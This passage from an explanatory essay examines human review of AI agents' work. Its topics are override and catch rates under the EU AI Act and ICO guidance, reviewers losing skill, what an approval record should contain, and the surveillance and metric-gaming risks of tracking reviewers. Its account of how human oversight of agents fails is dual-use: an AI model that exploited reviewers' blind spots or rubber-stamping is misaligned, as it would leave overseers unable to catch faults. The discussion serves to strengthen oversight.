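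How often people follow a system can therefore be legally relevant, but the judgment sets no threshold, and a high rate is ambiguous for the same reasons as the shop's 96%. An organisation could also lower the rate by having its staff reject a few cases at random, without reviewing any of them.

None of these provisions requires an organisation to measure override rates or catch rates. Article 12 doesn't list reviewers' decisions among the events to log, except that systems that identify people remotely from biometric data must record who verified the result. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to state how accurate the systems are, but not how accurate the people who review them are.

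The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, comes closest. In its guidance, it says that a key part of monitoring risk is analysing how often and why reviewers accept or reject an AI system's output. It also warns that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. But this is only guidance, and it concerns override rates rather than catch rates.

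### Reviewers who lose the ability to review

A reviewer may start with the necessary skill and lose it later. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) summarise this problem as "oversight degrades the overseer" and argue that it is likely with AI agents as they are now designed.

Mitchell and colleagues build on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, which described an irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice and knows less about the current situation, but must still step in when something unusual happens. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent produces plans, actions and reports faster than anyone can read them, and that its user must judge whether each step is safe while pursuing their own goal. They expect people to take shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable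 guide to what it will do.

If they are right, a shop can't use last year's training certificate to show that a clerk is still skilled, because the shop's own arrangements may have eroded the skill since then. A clerk who once worked out forty refunds a day, but has since only approved the agent's calculations, may no longer notice a wrong amount.

The evidence that people who supervise agents lose skill is still mostly indirect. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper reports no new experiment and relies on studies of other kinds of automation, users' own accounts and research on tasks such as writing essays with a language model. Reduced brain connectivity while someone writes an essay with AI doesn't show that a reviewer will catch fewer faults after a year. The testers' lower catch rate late in Claude Code sessions fits the argument, but a single session is too short to show lost skill.

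They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The first point is reasonable and shows that reviewing agents is harder, but it doesn't show that people get worse at it. A direct test would follow the same reviewers for months and compare their catch rate with that of similar people who still do some of the work themselves.

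Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations have reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI, rotate them between tasks and enforce breaks. They also recommend that nobody review work they would benefit from approving, and that employers drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. The employer controls these measures, so whether the shop adopted them is relevant when it wants to blame a clerk.

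### What a fuller record would hold

Records of scientific work can have the same weakness. Many AI research systems pause for a scientist to approve a hypothesis, some code or a draft. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous Research Agents* that if the system stores only "accept" or "reject", nobody can later distinguish a result the scientist examined from one they approved without examining.

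They add that a reviewer can check only what is visible. They describe an experiment by Wang and Wang in which people gave feedback on a coding agent's visible output while the bugs were in its code. The agent never completed a full task, but its work started to converge on a correct solution once the feedback could also draw on the code. A reviewer who sees only a finished document or a working screen may examine it carefully and still be unable to find the fault, so the record needs to include what the reviewer saw.

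The four conditions suggest most of the other contents.

| Condition | What to record | What the record still can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The screen as the reviewer saw it, the agent's version, and any evidence the reviewer opened | Whether the reviewer understood it |
| Time | The seconds between prompt and answer, the number of cases waiting, and any target for the shift | Whether a long pause was spent reading |
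| Skill | Training, recent practice without the agent, and the group's catch rate on planted errors | Whether this reviewer could have caught this fault |
| Authority | The options on offer, who could overrule a rejection, and what happened after earlier ones | Whether the reviewer felt free to refuse |

The record should also state whether the approval covered one action or, as with "don't ask again", a whole class of later ones. It should include what happened to the work afterwards, which can be labelled using Young's five dispositions. It should also name whoever set the payment limits, targets and staffing, because people will tend to blame the clerks if the log names them but not the managers.

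Some warning signs appear only over time. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, whether people fail to slow down as the agent's work becomes more complex, whether they stop asking for evidence when the stakes rise, and whether they disagree with the agent less often. Each of these can have an innocent cause, such as practice or a better agent, so the shop would also need results from planted errors or later audits.

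For large refunds, the record could also include what the clerk decided before seeing the agent's proposal. That decision would show whether the clerk would have paid $180 without the proposal.

### Watching the reviewers

A record of approvals that can protect a clerk also tracks the clerk's work minute by minute. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring oversight this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. Young would report results only for teams, and expects works councils and privacy offices to refuse individual scores.

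Group reporting suits questions about the system, such as whether clerks have enough time, but it works less well in small teams. Young proposes a minimum of 50 users for his adoption measures, so by that standard the shop could publish nothing about its ten clerks. A minimum helps protect individual clerks' results. Suppose the ten clerks each see ten planted errors and together catch 20 of the 100. If one clerk then leaves the team and a revised report for the remaining nine gives 20 out of 90, anyone with both reports can work out that the missing clerk caught none.

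Group figures also can't show who was responsible for a particular $1,800 refund, because that requires a record of the individual decision and who made it. The shop could separate the two uses by giving analysts counts without names and locking the detailed records until someone disputed a decision. It would log who opened the records and why, and could promise not to use them for pay or promotion. If the shop used AI to monitor and evaluate its clerks' performance, that tool could be a high-risk system under the AI Act, even though the refund agent probably isn't.

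Deleting records limits the harm they can do to workers, but it may also destroy evidence a worker needs for their defence. The AI Act requires records from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, while the GDPR doesn't allow an organisation to keep personal data for longer than its purpose requires. A shop might keep names for as long as customers can dispute a refund, and after that keep only counts. It would have to pause deletion whenever a dispute began. In the Cigna case, lawyers were still collecting evidence in August 2026 about a process that ProPublica had documented with figures from early 2022.

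Clerks may also make a show of diligence if they know the shop is measuring it. If the shop flags every approval that takes less than 20 seconds, clerks can leave the prompt open for 21. If it counts how often they open the order history, they can open it without reading it. Young similarly warns that, when adoption is measured, people can produce long sessions with an AI system without relying on it. If clerks do this, the shop's record will look better than before, and the shop might use it to argue that a clerk who missed a fault had plenty of time.

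A catch rate on planted errors is harder to fake, as long as the shop checks it against the false override rate. But scoring one clerk fairly takes months, which is another reason to use the results to assess the whole team. Review times are probably most useful when nobody has a target for them and managers use them to find workloads that make review impossible. For example, an average review time of 1.2 seconds is informative even without comparing doctors.

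The organisation usually controls the record, so it can choose which parts to disclose after something goes wrong. The public learned of Cigna's review times because reporters saw internal documents. A clerk accused over the $1,800 refund would need similar data about the screen, the queue and the manager's target. In the EU, employees can ask for a copy of the personal data their employer holds about them, but this may not cover staffing decisions or targets that don't mention them. The shop should give clerks the full record of any decision it holds against them, including the parts that concern their managers.
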